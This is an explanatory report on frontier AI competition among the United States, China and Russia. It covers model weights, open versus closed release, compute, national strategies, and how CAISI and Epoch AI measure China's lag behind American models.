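# Frontier AI competition among the United States, China and Russia, and the strategy of following the leaders

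## Models, weights and computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose means the same model can write software, summarise a treaty, answer a chemistry question or operate a computer. In late 2026, American companies make the strongest models. Chinese companies are some months behind and let anyone download most of their best models, and Russian companies are further back. Much of the rivalry depends on what a model physically is and how much computing power it takes to make and run one.

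### How a model is made

Almost every large model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Layers of small calculating units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. (Engineers also call weights parameters, and the two terms are interchangeable here.) At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In training, the developer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights by tiny amounts to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, over a good part of the internet, the predictions become good, and a network that predicts text well is also useful for many other tasks.

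This first stage, pre-training, is the expensive one. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed for computer graphics and which are good at doing many small calculations at once. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples or by rewarding good answers. This needs less computing power, or compute, though some developers now use a lot for it. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes its newest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more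 compute used for post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it where the developer stopped. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller body of data to fit the model to a task or language, at a small fraction of the original cost. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily Online, gives two examples. The screen manufacturer BOE built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open models, adding data from its own production lines. The AI Singapore programme worked with the Chinese company Alibaba to adapt Alibaba's Qwen model to Southeast Asian languages. Neither had to pay to train its own base model.

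Inference is running the finished model. Each time someone types a question, chips use the model's weights to compute an answer one word fragment, or token, at a time. This doesn't change the weights. A single answer takes little computing power, but a popular service needs large data centres to serve all its users. Developers have trained recent models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that such models do better on hard mathematics and science problems when they have more compute for that reasoning. So a country that obtains a strong model but has few chips will probably get less out of it than the developer does.

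### The file and who controls it

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. In November 2026 Moonshot put the file for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It holds 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install a free program that runs models and a second to start Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once downloaded to a user's own machines, the model works without an internet connection.

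A model like this is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run it and modify it. Companies and journalists usually call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch. This matters to a state that wants to learn how to build models as well as use them.

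A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and get answers back. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the tuned version also stays on the developer's computers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes that whoever deploys a closed model fully controls the points of access to it. The developer can refuse a customer, retire an old version or cut off a whole country, and a government with authority over the developer may be able to force it to do so. Nobody has this control over a model with open weights, because people can copy the file and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer also cannot stop users from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals to help with, for example, a cyberattack.

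Licences are a weak substitute. The American company Meta published the weights of its Llama models on terms that forbade military use. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama was used for Chinese military purposes anyway, and conclude that developers have limited ability to enforce such terms.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban could still restrict a published model, because users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from a company like Amazon or Microsoft, and the ban could cover both. This seems right for ordinary businesses. The argument is much weaker for a foreign state, which needs only one copy and can run it on its own machines, and the article concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities and companies abroad.

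Having the file still gives a country only limited independence, because a downloaded copy does not improve. Its holder keeps any flaws until someone publishes a better version, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. A country that relies on open weights can be fairly sure of keeping the models it has today, but it depends on others to publish next year's.

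### How people count compute

People use "compute" both for hardware and for an amount of calculation, and they measure it in several units:

- Operations. One addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Analysts use the total to describe the size of a training run.
- Operations per second. This is a speed, and it describes a chip or a data centre. The H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days at 40% of that speed get through roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.
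- Chips. Since one type of chip can be many times faster than another, analysts often convert a mixed stock into the number of H100s that would do the same work.
- Megawatts. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws something like 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. Power is easier to observe from outside than chips are, but it is a rough guide, because newer chips do more work per watt.

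The memory a model needs also depends on its numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes at least 70 of these chips at 16 bits and at least 18 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits lowers the model's quality, though often only slightly. The technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same two file sizes and remarks that being able to download this model is far from being able to run it locally.

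Running K3.1 Pro takes less computation than its file size suggests because its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights in each step of inference. The rest must still be accessible, normally in the chips' memory, since the next step may use different ones. Many chips calculate faster at lower precision, so a figure for operations per second means little unless the precision is given too.

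### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete realistic jobs by typing commands into a computer. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 from the American company Anthropic and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. On that evidence, the Chinese model is about level with very strong American ones. But 问舟 also reports that K3.1 Pro came 13th overall, and first among open-weight models, on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how models perform in real users' sessions. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, but a company chooses which results to include in its announcement. Scores can also be too high because test questions were included in the training data, a problem that most developers do not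 track or disclose, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### The main developers

The American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three keep their best models closed. In August 2025, OpenAI published two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since 2019. Google also has a family of small open-weight models called Gemma.

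The Chinese companies tend to publish the weights of their flagship models. Wang (2026), in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) as developers behind this shift. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Alibaba then previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would release those weights too, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Companies can release the weights somewhat later than the service. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and released the weights about twelve days later.

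Russia's two main developers are Sberbank, its largest commercial bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 profiles both in *消失的大国* (2026). Both companies also publish weights. Sberbank released its flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, to developers as open source in July 2026 (Ведомости, *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026). In September it presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning and promised to publish it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use (Ведомости, *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений*, 2026).

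Yandex released a base model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, in the same month. *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (Открытые системы, 2026) describes it as an experimental version for testing designs for a later reasoning model. It has 80 billion parameters, and Yandex trained it from scratch (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*). So Russian companies do train their own models, alongside whatever they take from abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 35 times as many parameters as the Yandex model, though parameter counts are only a crude guide to ability.

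A country outside the lead can download strong models for free and, if American companies will sell to it, pay to use stronger ones. This would save money, because someone else has paid for the pre-training, but it may not bring strategic advantage, meaning military, economic or political power relative to rivals. Those rivals can download the same models, so a country can become much better equipped without gaining on anyone. Russia is the harder test of whether following can bring an advantage, because it would have to get most of the benefit from models and methods that others made. China also follows, but it trains its own models soon after the Americans have shown what is possible.

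## What the United States, China and Russia are competing for

The term "AI race" usually covers several contests, and the same country need not lead in all of them. Countries compete to have the most capable model, to supply the largest share of the AI the world uses, to integrate AI most deeply into their economies and armed forces, and to stop depending on others for chips.

### The four contests

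American developers lead in frontier AI capability, though by less than benchmark scores suggest, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The leader gains a period in which it can do something that nobody else can. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model so that the US government and some companies could prepare for the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software.

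Share of use is harder to judge, but China probably leads by volume and the United States by revenue. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group analysis, reports that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. It also projects that China, with about 17% of the world's population, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. Lower prices help Chinese models compete. In May 2026 China's top model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens, against $11.25 for GPT-5.5, the top American one. But one download may serve a million people or nobody, and the token figure mostly reflects use inside China. The three largest American cloud providers hold more than $1.4 trillion in contracted future revenue, a good part of it from AI.

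Deployment has no clear leader either. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Lang and colleagues, although its robot density is still half the American level. Robots are a rough proxy for AI deployment, since many run on much older kinds of software. The United States has used AI in war on a very large scale. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how the Pentagon's Maven system, which combined Palantir's software with Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, considers Ukraine the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI, even though no Ukrainian company makes a frontier model. CEPA reports that AI guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from as low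 as 20% to as high as 80%.

None of the three countries is self-sufficient in chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced ones, and nearly all the machines that print the circuits come from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands are American partners, so the United States is in a much stronger position than China, which export controls cut off from ASML's best machines. Russia is in the weakest position. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian company that advertises a "sovereign" server design and fills it with AI chips from the grey market.

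Success in one contest can set a country back in another. In June 2026 Anthropic released a version of Mythos with built-in safeguards. Days later the US government, alarmed by the model's capabilities, ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Lang and colleagues recount that Anthropic could comply only by temporarily suspending the model for all customers. China, meanwhile, is limiting its developers' computing power now in the hope that guaranteed demand will improve Huawei's chips. State-funded data centres there must use domestic chips, and the authorities have stopped large technology companies, including ByteDance, from deploying American chips that Washington would let them buy. The move to domestic chips is still incomplete, as DeepSeek optimised its April 2026 model, V4, to run on Huawei chips but trained it at least partly on Nvidia's.

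The contests affect one another. Chips limit both training and inference, so a country that is short of them is at a disadvantage in every contest. JPMorganChase's analysts argue that wide use improves capability, because each deployment produces data and feedback for the next model. This applies mainly when the developer runs the service. When customers run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer receives no data unless they choose to share it. Publishing weights probably brings China influence over technical standards more reliably than it brings data.

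### How states steer the firms

Most of the competitors are companies. Späth cites an estimate that the private sector held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Governments therefore have to get what they want from firms that have their own customers and shareholders, and the three states go about this differently.

In the United States, private investors pay for the models and most of the data centres, and the government influences the industry mainly by controlling what companies may sell abroad. The Biden administration focused on denying China advanced chips. JPMorganChase's analysts attribute this to a belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China built it first. The Trump administration has given more weight to commercial leadership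 and promotes exports of whole "AI stacks", which are packages of chips, models, cloud services and software. AI companies lobbied for this change, arguing that lost sales abroad would leave them less money to stay at the frontier.

American policy in 2026 has also moved towards controlling the models themselves. Besides the June order to Anthropic, the White House brought together the heads of the leading laboratories over the summer to review a framework for vetting frontier models before release. CEPA describes the framework as voluntary for now.

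Beijing's industrial policy promotes AI across whole sectors of the economy through five-year plans and keeps American models out of the country, which leaves a very large home market to Chinese developers. Beijing has also increased its scrutiny of innovative companies that want to move abroad to reach American capital. The state's role in open release and low prices is less clear. CEPA attributes the prices to government subsidies, while Lang and colleagues attribute them to more efficient model designs and to open weights, which let Chinese laboratories build on one another's work. Both explanations could be right, and the mixture-of-experts design of the Kimi models reduces costs with or without subsidies. Xi Jinping has adopted openness as a national message, calling for open, globally shared AI under Chinese leadership at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

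Russia had few private AI companies to steer. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) counted 193 AI startups there, against 1,226 in China and 8,161 in the United States. The Kremlin has instead worked through large, state-linked companies such as Sberbank, the majority state-owned bank that now develops GigaChat. In May 2019 Putin told Sberbank to gather proposals for speeding up the country's AI development, and the bank produced the first draft of the national strategy, according to *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019). The final strategy is a basis for the plans of state corporations and of companies in which the state holds shares. In February 2026 Putin added a presidential commission to coordinate ministries, regions and the central bank, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

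### What each government says it wants

The main statement of American aims is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to its introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan lists over 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy and security. It supports open-source AI and has the Commerce and State Departments work with industry on exports. When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was for the world to continue to run on American technology.

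JPMorganChase's analysts describe the American strategy as a bet on the frontier. The spending fits that description, but getting other countries to use American products is at least as important in the plan. The events of June 2026 complicate that goal, because a foreign buyer who has seen Washington switch off a model has a good reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve.

China set out its aims earlier, in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. As JPMorganChase's analysts summarise it, the plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Later programmes put more weight on deployment. The "AI+" initiative, which began in 2024, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, services and public administration, with targets of more than 70% penetration for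 AI agents and "intelligent terminals" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets may be easier to hit than they look, since a phone with a built-in assistant could count as an intelligent terminal. The latest five-year plan, the fifteenth, adds the goal of self-reliance in semiconductors and computing power. The emphasis on adoption does not mean that China has decided to stay second, since it has kept its goal of leading in innovation by 2030.

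Russia's declared aim is the most disputed. The 2019 strategy, translated by CSET as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), seeks "leading positions the world over" in AI and entry into the group of world leaders. It also names technological sovereignty as a basic principle, defined as self-sufficiency achieved by using mainly domestic technology. Its ambitions are narrower elsewhere, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) summarised its target for 2030 as closing the gap with developed countries and leading only in certain areas.

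Putin signed a revision of Russia's AI strategy in February 2024, after sanctions and the arrival of chatbots had changed the situation. TASS reported about 40 pages of amendments, including a passage on the "unilateral restrictive measures" of unfriendly countries. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the revised strategy as making no claim to a place at the frontier. By Bondar's account, the strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, acknowledges that Russia has limited access to advanced computing, and concentrates on applications. Bondar writes that in practice Russian developers build on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

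The strategy's targets support her view. National computing capacity is to grow from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what 1,000 H100 chips do at the precision common in AI work. If the planners are using the higher precision usual for scientific supercomputers, the target is roughly 15,000 chips, because an H100 is much slower at that precision. Either number is below the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that developers use to pre-train a leading model. The adoption targets are far more ambitious: 95% of priority industries ready for AI, 80% of the workforce with basic AI skills, and 15,500 new specialists graduating each year, up from 3,048 in 2022.

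In December 2024, Putin said that Russia must become a world leader in creating AI as well as in spreading it, RFE/RL (2025) reported. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he asked for foundation models to be developed and trained entirely in Russia, without regard to foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). One motive is control of information. Putin has warned that foreign language models can influence entire populations, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development*.

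These statements show that Russia wants more than applications. They do not refute the CSIS reading, because a country can want its own models without expecting them to be the best. Bondar's claim that Russia builds on foreign models "rather than developing large foundational models from scratch" is too strong, since Yandex trained from scratch the base model it released in September 2026, Alice AI Foundation LLM.

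*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures the two aims separately. A country's AI power depends partly on the total compute it can use, from any source, and its sovereignty is the share of that compute it controls itself. A country that uses 100 units of compute and controls 20 of them has a sovereignty of 0.2. If it gives up the other 80, its sovereignty rises to 1, but its computing power falls by four fifths. The paper proposes a similar ratio for models. Russia faces this trade-off whenever an agency chooses between Qwen and a weaker domestic model, and the government has not settled the question. In February 2026, Vedomosti reported a call to define which areas may use open-source solutions and which may use only sovereign ones.

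### One race or several

JPMorganChase's analysts call the competition "fundamentally a two-country race", a description well supported on the supply side. By their figures, the United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, China 31.9 and Russia 1.2, and almost all the strong models come from the United States and China. But they think the two countries are trying to win in different ways, with Washington betting on the best models and Beijing on the widest adoption.

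Treating the competition as a race between two countries leaves out what Russia could gain by adapting models built elsewhere. If the Russian army adapted Alibaba's Qwen to its needs faster than its opponents adapted any model, the military balance would shift even though the ranking of models stayed the same. In a two-country race, this would count only, perhaps, as a sale for Alibaba.

Späth argues that the United States and China are in a different race from everyone else. Theirs is "first-past-the-post", in which whoever reaches the most powerful systems first gains an advantage that grows over time, so coming second is a serious loss. Every other country is in a contest over "managed dependency". It cannot control every layer of the technology because too many have only one or two suppliers, so it has to decide which to secure, which to concede and to whom. It can still do well because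 open models have tended to catch up with closed ones within months and are good enough for most of what a state wants to do. Späth cautions that this catching up is a recent pattern that may not continue.

Much of this fits Russia, which borrows models and imports chips. But "managed" suggests a buyer who can play suppliers off against each other, as a Gulf state can with American and Chinese companies. Sanctions have taken most of that choice away from Russia. It can download American weights but cannot openly buy American chips, and if China withheld something, Russia would have few other suppliers. Späth's account also leaves unclear what the United States or China would gain by coming first if copies of the leader's abilities reach everyone within months. The answer depends on whether a few months' lead can become permanent, and Späth asserts that it can more than he argues for it.

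CEPA says that who is winning depends on what you measure. It puts the United States ahead in capability and capital, China in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine in battlefield adoption. This answer comes closest to the four contests above. Its advantage is that a country without frontier models can lead in something that matters, but the risk is that with enough categories every country leads in one. CEPA does not say how much each contest matters, and Ukraine's lead in battlefield AI would count for little if it lost the war.

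Russia leads in none of the four contests and has a realistic chance only in deployment, mainly on the battlefield, where its direct rival is Ukraine. For Russia, Späth is probably right about the kind of game and CEPA about how to measure who is winning. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, found that some Russian military writers made a similar case before the full-scale invasion. They argued that a country that spends far less than the United States should concentrate on a few key trends rather than try to catch up in everything. But Ukraine can download the same open weights, and it can also get Western software and chips that sanctions keep from Russia.

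## How far behind China and Russia are

Capability lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of ability after the leader does. If an American model could first do a job in August 2025 and a Chinese model could first do it in April 2026, China's lag for that job was eight months. On broad sets of tests, the best public Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were five to eight months behind the American ones. Russian developers and officials say their own models are six months to a year behind the leaders, but they give no measurements.

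Researchers estimate how many months one country's models are behind another's from test scores, because they can't observe ability directly. A model can be ahead in mathematics and behind in programming, so researchers have to combine the scores into one scale and then compare models' positions on it with their release dates.

### How CAISI measures the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. Its method comes from school exams, where statisticians can use many pupils' answers to many questions to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at once. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the benchmark tasks as questions.

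Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI recorded which tasks each model solved, then found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the probability rises towards 1 as the model's ability increases. CAISI's main chart uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Five domains count equally: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

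The formula is easier to read in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model *i* solves task *j* are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players, and a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving the same task.

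DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times lower (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the ratio is somewhere between 11 and 18.

The gap matters more on harder tasks. The formula predicts that V4 Pro will succeed about 7% of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, and about 88% of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time. A customer with easy tasks might hardly notice the difference.

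To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and finds when the leading American model was at V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about 8 months. Over those months, the best American score rose by roughly 55 points a month. The lag is the gap in points divided by this rate, so the same 460-point gap would have meant a lag of about 16 months if American progress had been half as fast.

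### Objections to the method, and what the data answer

V4 Pro's 8 months come mostly from three of the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published scores:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
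| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

The result is open to question for several reasons. CAISI built two of the three decisive tests itself. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is not public, so outsiders cannot check it. V4 Pro's score on the cyber test is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and filled in the rest with the statistical model. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, and the only test of it in the table is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles. Performance on these puzzles may not matter to a business that wants a model to draft contracts.

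The formula also assumes that a better model is better at everything by the same factor, but the gaps in the table vary by subject. V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics, though this may be partly because both models score close to full marks, which leaves little room for a difference to show. FrontierScience is stronger evidence against the assumption, because GPT-5.5 leads by only five percentage points there despite being well short of full marks. "Fourteen times lower" is an average over abilities that differ a lot, so it can't be reliably applied to a particular job without checking the relevant test.

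CAISI also has an interest in the result. It belongs to the department that runs American chip export controls and promotes American AI abroad, and a clear American lead supports both policies. As precautions, it chose its tests before it saw the results, gave all models the same working budget and set-up, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

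The best evidence against these doubts comes from Epoch AI, a research group outside the government that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, puts V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. CAISI also matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, using a different mix of tests, so the 8-month gap it found probably doesn't depend on its private tests or on its being part of the government.

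CAISI used the same approach for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind publicly available models overall and about four months behind in cyber security.

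China's apparent two-month gain on the United States between April and June may be only partly real. The July assessment did not test abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, scoring 42% against 44%.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months through about the end of 2025. The shortest gap was four months, and the longest was 14 months, the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

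Epoch AI's newer scores, which run to mid-August 2026, show how long each American leader had to wait for a Chinese equal:

| American leader | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 months |
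| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5 months |

The waits seem to be getting shorter, but there are only six cases, and one strong Chinese release, Kimi K3, accounts for the last two. Many of the scores are also uncertain by at least two points in either direction, enough to move a match from one model to the next. By mid-August no Chinese model had scored as high as GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March.

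A second study, by Epoch AI, compares open-weight models with closed ones and finds a smaller gap. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, though Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its best models.

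The four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six, close to CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

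### Why other figures make the gap look smaller

Popular leaderboards suggest that China has almost caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites two of the best-known estimates. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, put the gap at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

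Months are a better measure of the gap between countries than percentages of a score, because they don't depend on how a scale is numbered. Neither the ECI nor CAISI's scale has a natural zero, so percentages are almost arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260, while on the ECI the difference between the same two models is 6%. Kimi K3 has 157.3 points on the ECI, about 3% below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time. Yet K3 had only just passed an American model that was five months old, and five points are more than a third of what the frontier gains in a year.

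Rankings also change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A single day's ranking will overstate China's position just after a big Chinese release and understate it the day before. An average over many days, like Epoch AI's, avoids most of this distortion.

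The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes in the week it was announced. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese developers have concentrated, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, which seems fair. A country that mainly wants cheap programming help could reasonably use the smaller number.

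A Chinese model can also be ahead of an older American model in one field and behind it in another. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that November, alongside Claude Opus 4, released that May. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67% for Opus 4. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it scored 56%, against 67% for Opus 4.

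Developers report the tests that suit them. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old, but CAISI measured it on PortBench as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none covered cyber security or very long documents. Epoch AI found that K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

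This can happen without cheating. If a test is public, engineers can practise on similar problems until the score goes up. A held-out test, whose questions the developer hasn't seen, is harder to prepare for. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for public tests. American companies also optimise for public tests, so a private test corrects the measured gap only to the extent that Chinese companies do so more.

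The Chinese state owns China Daily, so national interest there favors reporting a smaller gap. The article quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who said the gap had shrunk to two or three months. It also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who pointed to weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's tests found much the same weaknesses. Because Yu had no obvious reason to make China look worse, this agreement is better evidence than either side's headline figure.

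### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags given so far measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present abilities. A government deciding how to respond to a new American model may care more about how long the follower will need to match what the leader can do today.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. If the gap is *g* points, the backward-looking lag is *g* divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking lag is *g* divided by the follower's speed. For example, if the leader gained 14 points a year on the ECI and the follower gained ten, a seven-point gap would be a lag of about six months looking backward and more than eight months looking forward.

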